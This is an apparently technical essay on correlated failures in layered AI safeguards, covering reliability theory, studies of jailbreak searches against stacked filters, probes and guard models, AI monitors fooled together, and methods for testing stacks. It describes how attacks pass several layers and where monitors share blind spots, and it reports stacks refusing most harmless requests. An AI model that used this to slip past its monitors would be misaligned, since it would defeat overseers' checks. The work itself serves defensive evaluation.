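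Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how many extra programs a designer would need when some inputs are harder than others. In one hypothetical case, the average program fails with probability 0.0002, and no input defeats more than 10 percent of programs. If programs failed independently, a majority vote of five would fail on fewer than one in a billion inputs. With the varying difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee assumed, reaching that rate would take 17 programs.

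Majority voting can become less reliable as more programs vote. If 60 percent of possible programs fail on some input, a majority vote among many programs is more likely to fail on it than a single program. The same would be true of a stack that blocks a reply only when most of its classifiers flag it.

These figures are averages over the programs or layers that people might have built. A particular pair can do much better or much worse, so Littlewood and colleagues conclude that developers must measure the dependence in their own system.

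### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In 1986, John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, reported the best-known experiment on independence in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the two universities had written 27 programs to the same specification. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

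The students were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program then had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that a common set would not filter out shared faults. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already undergone several million tests.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply only about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99 percent level.

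In their table of joint failures, one Virginia program failed 323 times, and one Irvine program failed with it every time. If the two had failed independently, less than one joint failure would be expected. Used as parallel layers, they would have failed exactly as often as the Virginia program by itself. By contrast, another Virginia program and the least reliable Irvine program failed together 15 times, close to the 11 expected under independence.

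Some programs failed together because the students who wrote them had the same gap in knowledge. To check whether three points lie on a line, a program can calculate the angle between them and test whether it is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot one of these cases. The mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and whenever the second program failed, the first did too. Knight and Leveson blamed a poor understanding of geometry, since the specification was clear.

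According to Littlewood and colleagues, systems in the experiment that took a majority vote among three of the programs were on average ten times as reliable as single programs. But some of these systems were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a proponent of N-version programming, and several former students disputed the result. They said that Knight and Leveson had followed a "casual programming process", chosen too small a problem and used too few acceptance tests. They argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults, and said their own experiments had given different results.

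In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that they could find no evidence that UCLA had tested for independence. The main UCLA study had counted identical faults among six programs, but different faults can make programs fail on the same input. The study's specification was 64 pages long and prescribed algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. A NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities and 921,000 inputs also rejected independence, and one of the critics, John Kelly, worked on it.

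The critics may have been right that a stricter process would produce fewer shared faults, but Knight and Leveson said that no controlled experiment had yet shown this. They claimed only that independence had failed for one small problem, and they did not know whether the result extended to others. We can't infer the correlation between two AI classifiers from student programs written in the 1980s. But a developer who assumes that layers fail independently because separate teams built them is relying on an argument that failed both times researchers tested it at this scale.

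### Layers designed to fail differently

Eckhardt and Lee's model draws both programs from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered programs that teams develop by deliberately different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the probability that both programs fail is

$$P = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \operatorname{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B)$$

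A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for method A tend to be easy for method B, the two programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* extended the result to redundant systems in general.

The earlier example shows how much this could matter. Suppose again that, for each layer, 10 percent of attacks get through 91 percent of the time, but that these are no longer the same attacks for both layers.

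| Share of one layer's hard attacks that are also hard for the other | Probability of passing both |
|---|---|
| All | 0.083 |
| Half | 0.042 |
| One in ten | 0.010 |
| None | 0.0019 |

Tests of the layers one at a time would give the same two bypass rates in every row.

A weak layer can help more than a strong one if it fails independently of the existing layer. Adding a second layer of the same kind, which stops nine in ten attacks on its own, brings the share of attacks that get through to 0.083. Adding an independent layer that stops only one in five brings it to 0.08. If the independent layer stopped only one in ten, the share would be 0.09, and the developer would do better with the second layer of the same kind.

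Littlewood and Miller also studied how to spread a few methods over many programs when the system needs only one working program. With five programs and three equally good methods, using two of the methods twice and the other once is better than using one of them three times. They found no such simple rule for majority votes among three programs, where using different methods can make the system less reliable.

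Negative covariance is hard to demonstrate. Littlewood and colleagues wrote in 2001 that nobody could justify assuming it in a real application. The example they cite came from a rather contrived experiment with deliberately planted errors, and detecting the negative covariance took 42 programs. Without evidence of negative covariance, a developer cannot treat the product estimate as a cautious upper limit.

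Layers that look different can also share a weakness. Anthropic's separate input and output classifiers read different text, but attacks split between the question and the answer got past both.

### When an attacker chooses the inputs

These models come from reliability engineering, where nobody is trying to find the hard inputs. In *Redundancy and diversity in security*, Littlewood and Strigini (2004) argued that a probabilistic approach is also valid for security, in areas such as intrusion detection. They argued that basic insights about redundancy and diversity from reliability and safety also apply, including those about independence between layers of defence.

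A filter that always gives the same verdict on the same text still has a probability of failure, because which attack will come next is uncertain. Littlewood and colleagues had already made this argument for software, which also fails every time someone repeats the input that triggers a fault.

An attacker can change that distribution. In the first example, the same 10 percent of attacks are hard for both layers to stop. If attackers learn to send hard attacks half the time, each layer's bypass rate rises from 0.1 to 0.46, and the probability of passing both rises from 0.083 to 0.41. If they send only hard attacks, the probability of passing both reaches 0.83. The correlation is then zero and the product estimate is exact, because all the attacks are equally hard to stop. A low correlation therefore doesn't show that the stack is strong, and a correlation measured on one set of attacks may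 not hold for another.

Malicious action also complicates the choice of design by creating trade-offs beyond those that designers of safe systems already know, as Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini note in *Diversity for Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*.

### A common cause sets a floor

Reliability engineers also use a simpler model based on the beta factor, $\beta$, which is the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause. For example, two pumps may each have faults of their own, but if they share a power supply, a power cut stops both. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies the model to AI agents and the AI systems that audit them.

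In terms of safeguards, let $\gamma$ be the probability that a common cause lets an attack past every layer. Otherwise, the attack passes each layer independently with probability $q$. For $k$ equally good layers, the bypass rate of one layer, the beta factor and the stack bypass probability are

$$p = \gamma + (1-\gamma)q, \qquad \beta = \frac{\gamma}{p}, \qquad P_k = \gamma + (1-\gamma)q^k$$

Adding layers shrinks $q^k$ towards zero but leaves $\gamma$ unchanged. However many layers the developer adds, the stack bypass probability stays above $\gamma$.

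Suppose that on the chat route, one in ten of the attacks that pass the output monitor do so because of something that also defeats the filter. Then $\gamma$ is 0.001, and the route's bypass probability is 0.0019, nearly twice the product estimate. If the developer adds a third layer that is as good as the filter but has the same weakness, the product estimate falls to 0.0001, while the true probability falls only to 0.0011.

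Ghanem and Al-Bander report that the safety standard IEC 61508 gives expected beta factors of about 0.005 to 0.05 for programmable electronics of diverse design. Their figure for AI is far higher and is based on an earlier study, in which nine language models from seven families acted as judges and together provided about as much information as two independent judges. The design effect, the same correction used for repeated attempts by one person, implies a correlation of about 0.44 between the judges. With that correlation, the beta factor could be as high as 0.46 if each judge misses 10 percent of faults.

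Those judges scored generated text, so Ghanem and Al-Bander call the comparison with audits indicative. The value of 0.46 is also an upper limit, because other models fit the same data. In one of them, difficulty varies smoothly from fault to fault, and no fault is certain to escape every reviewer. The table gives the probability that a fault escapes every reviewer if each one misses 10 percent of faults.

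| Reviewers | Independent | $\beta$ = 0.05 | $\beta$ = 0.46 | Smooth difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0059 | 0.047 | 0.032 |
| 9 | 0.000000001 | 0.0050 | 0.046 | 0.0094 |

The last two columns agree for one and two reviewers but differ by a factor of five for nine reviewers. A developer who had measured every pair of layers perfectly would still not know which column applied. To find out, the developer would need results from at least three layers on the same attacks.

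### What AI safeguards have in common

Language models have made code cheap to write, which has revived interest in N-version programming. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes people experimenting with many programs written from the same specification. Knight and Leveson's students wrote their programs separately, but Ghanem and Al-Bander consider AI systems a worse case because systems built on the same underlying model share components from the start.

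They list the components that an auditor and the system under audit may share, including the model family and version, the data used for fine-tuning and alignment, the tools, the guardrails and the hosting. If shared component $c$ causes a joint miss with probability $\gamma_c$, and the components do so independently, the floor is

$$\gamma = 1 - \prod_c (1-\gamma_c)$$

Each shared component raises the floor on joint misses, and replacing one with something different lowers it. If an auditor and the system it audits each miss 10 percent of faults, and their misses are independent, both miss the same fault only 1 percent of the time. If the floor for similar auditors is above 1 percent, one independent auditor is better than any number of similar ones.

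Ghanem and Al-Bander then calculate how many faults a second system would catch among those the audited system missed. Their beta factors are assumptions, except for the 0.46 derived from the judges.

| What the auditor shares with the audited system | Assumed beta factor | Missed faults the auditor catches |
|---|---|---|
| Same model family, tools and hosting | 0.90 | 10% |
| Different model version, some shared tools, guardrails or hosting | 0.70 | 29% |
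| Different model family, vendor and tools | 0.46 | 51% |
| No shared learned component | 0.05 | 86% |

An independent auditor would catch 90 percent. The order of the rows follows from the model, but the percentages are only as accurate as the assumed factors, and nobody has measured $\gamma_c$ for any of the components.

The list is still useful for examining a safeguard stack. Both stages of Anthropic's production cascade rely on Claude models, so by Ghanem and Al-Bander's criteria they share a model family with the protected model's own refusals. This overlap is a good reason to test the cascade and the refusals on the same attacks, but it does not show how strongly they are correlated.

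Changing the model does not remove every common cause of failure. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that a fixed rule-based check shares no model with an AI system, but it may read the same records through the same connection and inherit any errors in them. The people who wrote the check may also have misunderstood the task in the same way as those who set up the AI system. Even with no shared component, some faults may be hard for everyone to detect, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

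Experiments with AI monitors that approve payments support the concern about shared records. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) found that monitors reading the same source of evidence tended to be fooled together, even when they used different models.

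## What happened when safeguards tested one by one were assembled and attacked?

Layers that share components may fail together, but a developer can learn how often they do only by testing the same layers both separately and together. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven safeguards this way. Without the strongest safeguard, the assembled stack let through more attacks than expected from the separate tests. With all seven, it refused far more harmless requests than expected. The study first appeared in August 2026, and a revised version in November reversed one of its main results.

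### Seven layers, two models and two kinds of attack

Two layers check only the prompt's text. A likelihood filter blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability, such as strings of random characters, and a token-anomaly filter blocks text with unusual surface features. Two more layers are probes that read the protected model's activations, one about halfway through the network and one nearer its start. A guard model, Llama Guard 3, classifies both the prompt and the reply.

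The last two layers change what the model produces instead of blocking anything. A refusal-priming prompt adds text to the model's context that makes a refusal more likely. A perturbation aggregator makes several slightly altered copies of the prompt, has the model answer each one, and returns an answer from whichever group is larger, refusals or non-refusals.

Alotaibi and Ahmed placed these layers around two open-weight models from 2023: Vicuna-7B, which has weak safety training, and Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses much more readily. They used 100 harmful requests, called behaviours, from a public benchmark that also has 100 harmless requests on matching subjects.

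Each attempt was a whole automated search for a prompt that would pass the layer and draw a harmful answer for one behaviour. An attempt passed if an automatic grader judged the final answer harmful. The first attack family recombined parts of earlier prompts and tried a median of 720 candidates per behaviour. The second used a language model that rewrote its own request after reading the reply, and tried 24. Three replicates with different random seeds gave 300 attempts per layer.

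The table shows the results for Vicuna when each layer was the only one in place.

| Layer | Attacks that passed, first family | Attacks that passed, second family | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.39 |
| Early probe | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Token-anomaly filter | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Middle probe | 0.73 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
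| Likelihood filter | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Perturbation aggregator | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Guard model | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.26 |

The guard model provided nearly all the protection against the first family. The aggregator helped a little, and the other five layers made no measurable difference.

### Three meanings of failing together

Suppose a developer attacks a filter and a guard separately, and both searches succeed on all 100 behaviours. This doesn't show that the two layers would fail together, because the searches may have found different prompts, and perhaps none of the prompts that beat the filter would get past the guard. An attacker who faces both layers at once might find a prompt that passes both for every behaviour, or for none.

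Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore measure three quantities:

1. Whether the same behaviours are reachable past each layer, using a separate search against each one.
2. Whether layers fail on the same prompt, using one set of prompts for all of them.
3. What an attacker achieves against the assembled stack, using a search that faces every layer at once.

The correlation formula for two layers needs the second quantity, because the formula describes a single attempt that meets both layers. Even a correct value covers only the prompts in the test set, and an attacker who searches against the whole stack will produce others. Developers ultimately want the third quantity, but it doesn't show which layers are useful, since one layer may do all the blocking in a stack that lets through 2 percent of attacks.

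### Separate attacks reached the same behaviours

Among the 15 pairs of layers that exclude the guard model, the correlation between which behaviours attacks got past one layer and which they got past the other ranged from 0.488 to 0.646, which looks like evidence of shared blind spots.

Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack several times against Vicuna with no safeguards, so any agreement between runs had to come from the attack, the behaviours or the grader. The correlation between runs averaged 0.620 and ranged from 0.564 to 0.658 across the three pairs. Five of the 15 pairs of layers had correlations above that average, but by at most 0.026. No pair of layers could be distinguished from two attacks on a model without safeguards, so a developer can't use these correlations to identify which layers have similar weaknesses.

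The layers were still far from independent. Most of the correlation arose because Vicuna answers some behaviours much more readily than others, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model of difficult inputs. Adjusting for how often each behaviour got through with no safeguards cut the average correlation by 71 percent, from 0.585 to 0.171. The same adjustment cut it by 34 percent on Llama-2 and by 48 percent with the second attack family on Vicuna, so the share due to difficulty depends on both the model and the attack.

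Practically every behaviour that got past the guard model also got past the likelihood filter, even though the correlation between the two was only about 0.11. That is about the highest correlation possible when one layer lets through 3 percent of attacks and another lets through 72 percent. So the low correlations for pairs that include the guard, from 0.014 to 0.110, don't necessarily mean that it complements the other layers well.

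### The same prompts sent to every layer

For the second quantity, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected the final prompts from eight searches, one against each layer and one against unprotected Vicuna. They sent all 800 prompts to every layer and to unprotected Vicuna.

The likelihood filter and the early probe had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked any prompts, so both passed on Vicuna's own answers. The token-anomaly filter blocked 7 prompts, the middle probe 30, and the guard 786. Without results for the unprotected model, one could easily mistake two inactive layers for two active layers that miss the same attacks.

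High block rates can mislead too. On Llama-2, the middle probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but its results correlated at 0.965 with those of the unprotected model. Nearly every prompt it blocked would have failed against the model anyway. A developer who multiplied the model's own bypass rate by the 36 percent of prompts the probe let through would count the same protection twice.

The same problem appears in newer models without any attacker. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, sent 647 harmful requests, each in three wordings, to seven monitors and to Gemma-4-31B, a 2026 model. A request counted as answered if Gemma complied at least once in eight tries. For all three wordings, every monitor caught a larger share of the requests that Gemma refused than of those it answered.

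With directly worded requests, for example, Gemma answered 11 percent, and Llama Guard 3 missed 65 percent of the ones Gemma answered. About 7.1 percent of all requests therefore got past both, nearly three times the 2.5 percent estimated by multiplying Gemma's 11 percent by Llama Guard's overall miss rate of 23 percent.

Adding more monitors did not solve the problem. Karne tested monitors on 344 requests that Gemma refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly. The best single monitor missed 153 of them. All seven together missed 184 when their combined false alarms were held to the same 1 percent limit, because each monitor had to be made less sensitive.

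### More attacks passed than the separate tests predicted

Alotaibi and Ahmed then used the first attack family against assembled stacks. For each stack, they predicted a success rate equal to the share of behaviours on which the separate searches against all its layers had succeeded. Unlike a product of the layers' rates, this intersection does not assume that layers are independent, because it accounts for some behaviours being easy to reach past every layer.

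In the table, the product estimates are calculated from the published rates for single layers. The other figures are the study's own.

| Stack | Best single layer | Product estimate | Intersection | Measured end to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, six layers without the guard | 0.647 | 0.14 | 0.473 | 0.573 |
| Vicuna, all seven layers | 0.030 | 0.004 | 0.017 | 0.023 |
| Llama-2, six layers without the guard | 0.053 | below 0.00004 | 0.013 | 0.063 |
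| Llama-2, all seven layers | 0.013 | below 0.000001 | 0.003 | 0 of 300 |

Both six-layer stacks let through significantly more attacks than predicted from the intersection, as did four two-layer stacks around Vicuna. None of those four did better than its stronger layer alone. The six-layer stack around Vicuna let through a smaller share of attacks than its best layer alone (0.573 versus 0.647), but this improvement was less than half of that predicted from the intersection.

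The product estimate was much worse: it was a quarter of the measured rate for the six layers around Vicuna, and more than 1,500 times too low for those around Llama-2. Much of the error for Vicuna arises because each layer's rate is for that layer and the model together, so multiplying six of them counts Vicuna's own resistance six times.

Dividing each layer's rate by 0.74 before multiplying, so that Vicuna is counted only once, gives an estimate of 0.64, slightly above the measured 0.573. That closeness isn't much of a success for the correction, because most of the six layers had almost no effect. For Llama-2, the same correction gives at least 0.16, more than twice the measured 0.063.

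The correction fails for Llama-2 because the layers were tested on different attacks. Searches against the aggregator succeeded on 50% of behaviours, compared with 14.7% for searches against Llama-2 with no safeguards. Most of that difference came from the prompts. In one replicate, unprotected Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 42% of the prompts found by the search against the aggregator. When each layer's rate comes from its own search, the rates apply to different sets of attacks, so no formula can reliably combine them.

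### Why the intersection was too low

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between the intersection and the measured rate to interactions among the layers. But their figures imply that much of the gap could arise without any interaction, because the searches are partly random.

One search against unprotected Vicuna succeeds on 0.74 of behaviours. With a correlation of 0.620 between searches, two of them both succeed on only

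$$0.74^2 + 0.620 \times 0.74 \times 0.26 \approx 0.67$$

Even with no safeguards, the share of behaviours on which two separate searches both succeed is therefore about 0.07 lower than the share on which a single search succeeds. The gaps for the four two-layer stacks were 0.067 to 0.087. For six searches, the drop depends on how difficulty varies between behaviours. If difficulty follows a beta distribution, all six searches succeed on about 0.56 of behaviours, so chance alone could produce a larger gap than the 0.100 that Alotaibi and Ahmed observed.

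A different effect can make the intersection too high. Separate searches may find six prompts that each pass one layer, even though no single prompt passes all six. This happened in the August version of the study. The intersection gave a pass rate of 0.190 for the six-layer stack around Vicuna, but the search found no prompt that passed every layer for any of the 100 behaviours.

The filter settings are one likely reason for the reversal. The main results in August used thresholds set on the same 100 harmless requests that served as test data. For the revised version, Alotaibi and Ahmed set the thresholds on separate data, which made the token-anomaly filter less strict and raised the share of attacks passing it from 0.35 to 0.64. Having to pass every layer at once hinders an attack much less when most layers let nearly everything through.

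A developer can't correct for this with a standard safety margin, because the intersection can be too high or too low. The August result also comes from only one search with a fixed budget.

### The assembled stack refused most harmless requests

A user with a harmless request gets an answer only if no layer stops it and the model does not refuse. Every added layer can therefore keep more harmless requests from being answered, even if it stops no attacks. When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the layers around Vicuna separately, at least one layer led to a refusal on 60 of the 100 harmless requests. The assembled seven-layer stack refused 83 in all three replicates.

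The 83 included 23 requests that no layer had refused by itself. These results didn't depend on a search for attacks, so they are much clearer evidence of interaction between layers than the results for harmful requests. The refusal-priming prompt and the aggregator both alter the model's input, so each can change the input the other acts on, and the probes read activations that the other layers have already affected.

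An estimate that assumes independent refusals is 0.81, which is close to the measured 0.83 only by coincidence. Vicuna itself refuses 8 percent of harmless requests, and the estimate counts those refusals once for each layer. Counting them only once in total lowers the estimate to about 0.68.

The stack refused 398 of the 400 harmless requests in a second set. Both sets contain requests that resemble harmful ones, so the stack would probably refuse fewer everyday requests. The middle probe, for example, blocked about 2 percent of ordinary instructions but 26 percent of the matched harmless requests.

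Even so, the seven-layer stack would be a poor choice for a product. The guard model alone let through 3.0% of attacks from the first family and refused 26% of the matched harmless requests. Adding the other six layers reduced successful attacks to 2.3%, a difference that could easily be chance, and raised refusals of harmless requests to 83%. According to the August version, the stack was built for measurement and deliberately included similar layers, so a better selection might refuse fewer harmless requests.

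Using separate test results, the August version estimated that refusing a request only when at least two of the seven layers blocked it would lower the false refusal rate from 0.52 to 0.30. It would also raise the share of successful attacks from 0.01 to 0.19.

*How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?* (2025) distinguishes between defences that make a model refuse more of everything and defences that help it tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A developer who combines several of the first kind should expect many false refusals. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) reports that the same defence can cause very different rates of false refusal on different models.

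By contrast, Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, found that well-chosen combinations gave substantial protection with little loss of usefulness. They tested 19 attacks and 15 defences, and screened out combinations that made the models much less useful before measuring how well the rest stopped attacks. But they measured usefulness by the quality of answers to normal instructions, which is an easier test than responding to harmless requests that sound dangerous.

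### The best layer depended on the attack

The guard model let through 3% of attacks from the first family and 19% from the second, even though the second used only a thirtieth as many candidates. The guard often classified the first family's prompts as jailbreaks, but it classified many of the second family's requests as harmless.

The refusal-priming prompt, by contrast, had no measurable effect on the first family but was the best single layer against the second, letting through 0.07 of attacks compared with 0.22 for unprotected Vicuna. A developer who tested only with the first family would have kept the guard and probably discarded the prompt.

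These differences also affect how a developer should divide a test budget. Suppose the seven layers were independent, and the developer applied the rule for known rates to the single-layer results. The guard would get about 60 percent of the tests if the developer used the first attack family's results, but less than 14 percent with the second's. A pilot that uses one attack family can therefore lead to a poor division of tests for another.

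Attacks designed for layered defences can change the result even more. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) report that conventional attacks never succeeded against one safeguard pipeline on a set of catastrophic misuse requests, while an attack of this kind succeeded 71 percent of the time.

### How far the results can be trusted

The grader was a source of error in every comparison. When Alotaibi and Ahmed had it judge identical responses again, in 4.7 percent of cases it changed its verdict on whether the attack had succeeded. It also declined to judge 240 of 8,003 responses. A second grader judged 167 of those 240 to be successful attacks, so counting all the missing verdicts as failed attacks would have made the layers look safer.

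One author then labelled 618 responses without seeing the grader's verdicts. Most were cases where the grader had returned a refusal or conflicting verdicts. The author counted 494 as successful attacks, compared with 402 under the automatic labels. Using the human labels raised the success rate for each layer by at most 0.06 and did not change the conclusion about pairs of layers. Errors of this size can't explain the difference between success rates of 0.03 with the guard and 0.74 with no safeguard.

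Random misses by the grader could affect the comparison between the intersection and the assembled stack, because they lower the intersection more than the end-to-end result. A behaviour drops out of the intersection if the grader misses a successful attack in any one of six separate searches. In a search against the assembled stack, the grader has only one chance to make that mistake for each behaviour.

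The models were also small and old by 2026 standards, and every attack was a single message. The tests used only one search method for each attack family, whereas a real attacker could switch between methods. The numerical results are therefore weak evidence about the safeguards around current commercial models.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) provides a partial check with newer models. The layers allow or block actions proposed by an AI agent, such as deleting a database. One layer is a set of 174 fixed rules, and the others are language models acting as judges. Nobody adapted the actions to get past the layers.

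The test set included 560 actions that the layers should have blocked. In one pair of judges, each judge missed 10.5 percent of these actions. If their misses were independent, both would have missed about 1.1 percent, but both missed 5.2 percent. The fixed rules missed 13.4 percent. The rules and one of these judges both missed 1.3 percent, close to the 1.4 percent expected if their misses were independent. Only seven actions got past that second pair, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 2.6 percent.

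The rules don't use any model output, which may be why they and the judges failed on different actions. Yang warns that an attacker who knows the rules could write an action that none of them matches. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 52.9 percent of the dangerous actions in a collection from areas they were not designed for.

Yang also found that improving one layer does not always improve the whole stack. Extra rules for cloud services lowered the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 percent, counting actions sent to a human for review as missed. But the extra rules caught no more of the actions that a group of three judges had let through. Changing whether referrals to a human counted as missed reversed five of the study's conclusions.

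Strong safeguards are the hardest to study this way. The seven-layer stack around Llama-2 stopped all 300 attacks. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the attack success rate is about 0.01, or somewhat more because all three rounds used the same 100 behaviours. Stopping all 300 is compatible with both the intersection estimate of 0.003 and the product estimate of less than 0.000001.

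## Can layers be tested one at a time without assuming independence?

Testing layers separately can mislead because each layer faces different attempts, so nobody learns which attempts would have passed them all. Hardware engineers often cannot avoid this problem, since testing a pump provides no information about the valve next to it. But an AI developer can turn off blocking, send the same prompt to every layer, and have each layer record whether it would have blocked the prompt. The developer then does not need to divide the budget among layers, as long as most of it is spent on producing attacks rather than running the layers.

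Suppose the two layers on the invented chat route have a correlation of 0.1, so the true bypass probability is 0.004 instead of 0.001. On average, 1,000 attempts in logging mode would give these counts:

| | Monitor passes | Monitor stops |
|---|---|---|
| Filter passes | 4 | 96 |
| Filter stops | 6 | 894 |

The top left cell gives an estimate of 0.004 without assuming independence. Its relative standard error is 0.50, the same as for 1,000 end-to-end tests, because both methods count the attempts that pass both layers. The advantage of logging is that the other cells help show whether the layers are correlated. Ten attempts pass the monitor, and four of those also pass the filter. If the layers were independent, four or more of the ten would pass the filter only about 1 percent of the time, so a typical run would reveal the correlation.

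A thousand attempts are too few to reveal a weak correlation between two layers. If the correlation is 0.014, the expected number of attempts that get past both layers is 1.4, compared with 1 if the layers were independent. Multiplying the two layers' pass rates would then give an estimate about 30 percent too low.

### What a blocking layer hides

In a deployed stack, an attempt usually ends at the first layer that blocks it. The 900 attempts in the bottom row of the table then never reach the monitor, so that row becomes a single count. The developer can still estimate the stack bypass probability, since 4 of 1,000 attempts pass both layers. But the developer can't tell from these counts why the monitor lets through 4 of the 100 attempts that reach it. The monitor may let through 4 percent of all attacks, or it may let through only 1 percent but share a weakness with the filter. In the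 first case the developer should improve the monitor, and in the second it may do better to replace one of the layers with something different.

More information is lost when a strong layer comes early. Alotaibi and Ahmed sent 800 prompts to seven layers, and the guard model blocked 786. If the guard had come first and ended those attempts, the other six layers would have received only 14 prompts.

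In a cascade, a later classifier runs only on the traffic that earlier ones pass on, so it gives no verdict on the rest. Cunningham and colleagues report that in an early version of Anthropic's cascade, only about 10 percent of traffic went on to the second classifier. To find out whether the first classifier fails to pass on attacks that the second would catch, testers have to run the second on some of the other 90 percent.

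Blocking does save money when the later layers are expensive to run. Suppose a verdict from the monitor costs one unit and a verdict from the filter costs a hundredth of a unit. With 1,000 units, the developer has three options:

| Which attempts the monitor scores | Attempts | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All | 990 | 0.50 |
| Those that pass the filter | 9,090 | 0.17 |
| Those that pass, and a random tenth of the rest | 5,000 | 0.22 |

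The second option gives the best estimate of the stack bypass probability but leaves the monitor's own bypass rate unknown. The third is a reasonable compromise. It includes monitor verdicts on about 450 attempts that the filter blocked, about three of which would pass the monitor.

### Conditional bypass rates

The developer can also estimate the stack bypass probability one layer at a time without assuming independence. The chain rule of probability gives

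$$P = p_1 \times p_{2\mid 1} \times p_{3\mid 1,2} \times \cdots$$

Here $p_{2\mid 1}$ is the second layer's conditional bypass rate, meaning its bypass rate among attempts that passed the first layer. The third rate applies to attempts that passed the first two, and so on. On the chat route with a correlation of 0.1, the filter lets through 0.1 of all attempts and the monitor lets through 0.04 of those, so 0.004 of all attempts pass both. The product estimate is wrong because it uses the monitor's rate for all attempts, 0.01, instead of 0.04.

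*Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested detectors of indirect prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material a model will read. The study ran the attacks on two models whether or not the detectors caught them. Among attacks that two production detectors missed, 39 to 44 percent succeeded, compared with 37 to 46 percent of those they caught. The paper treats this as a weakness because the detectors were no better at catching attacks that work than attacks that fail. But since missed attacks succeeded about as often as attacks overall, multiplying the detectors' miss rates by the overall success rates would have been roughly right here. For harmful requests, Karne found instead that monitors more often missed the ones that the model answered.

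The allocation rule for known rates still works if conditional rates replace the ordinary ones and the attempts sent to the second layer are fresh draws from those that pass the first. Each layer then gets tests in proportion to $a_i$, its relative standard error after a single test, calculated from its conditional rate. On the chat route, this is 3 for the filter and about 4.9 for the monitor. Out of 1,000 tests, the filter gets about 380 and the monitor about 620, which gives a relative standard error of 0.25. The monitor gets fewer than the 768 it would get under independence, because attempts that have passed the filter are more likely than attempts in general to pass the monitor. Using the old division would raise the error only slightly, to 0.26.

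The order of the layers matters more. In logging mode, the developer can put the monitor first in the calculation, with a rate of 0.01, and the filter second, with a conditional rate of 0.4. The best relative standard error is then 0.35. It is better to start with the layer that is easier to pass.

### Where 620 survivors come from

These figures omit the attempts needed to find inputs for the monitor's 620 tests. Each test needs an attempt that has already passed the filter, which lets through one in ten, so finding 620 takes about 6,200 raw attempts. Sending those 6,200 attempts through the whole route would give a relative standard error of 0.20, which is better than the 0.25 from the division that seemed efficient.

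With fresh attempts only, the chain rule saves nothing. If $N$ attempts start, $k_1$ pass the filter and $k_2$ of those pass the monitor, the estimate is

$$\frac{k_1}{N}\times\frac{k_2}{k_1} = \frac{k_2}{N}$$

This is the end-to-end estimate. To do better, the developer has to get more than one monitor test out of each survivor.

Physicists faced this problem in the 1950s. Kahn and Harris studied the energies of particles passing through material, and Rosenbluth and Rosenbluth studied the shapes of long molecules. According to *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014), both pairs introduced forms of what is now known as multilevel splitting. The simulation starts many particles and sets a series of levels between the start and the rare event. Whenever a particle reaches a level, the simulation replaces it with several copies, and each copy then moves on at random. *Unbiased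 simulation of rare events in continuous time* (2021) gives the estimate for $N_0$ starting particles, $N_m$ particles that reach the last level and $R_i$ copies at level $i$:

$$\hat P = \frac{N_m}{N_0\,R_1R_2\cdots R_{m-1}}$$

In a common variant, the simulation draws a fixed number of particles from the survivors at each level, which keeps the population from dying out or growing too large.

For safeguards, the layers can serve as levels. A language model's replies are usually random, so a developer can take a prompt that has passed the input filter, generate 16 replies to it, and send each one to the output monitor. On the chat route, about 38 of 380 attempts would pass the filter, and 16 replies to each would provide roughly the 620 monitor tests.

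But replies to the same prompt tend to have the same outcome, so if the monitor misses one, it will probably miss others. The table shows how much this matters.

| Correlation between outcomes from the same survivor | Relative standard error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.81 |

A thousand end-to-end tests would give 0.50, so reusing survivors this way helps only if the correlation is below about 0.3. When the correlation is high, the developer should make fewer copies and spend more of the budget on new attempts.

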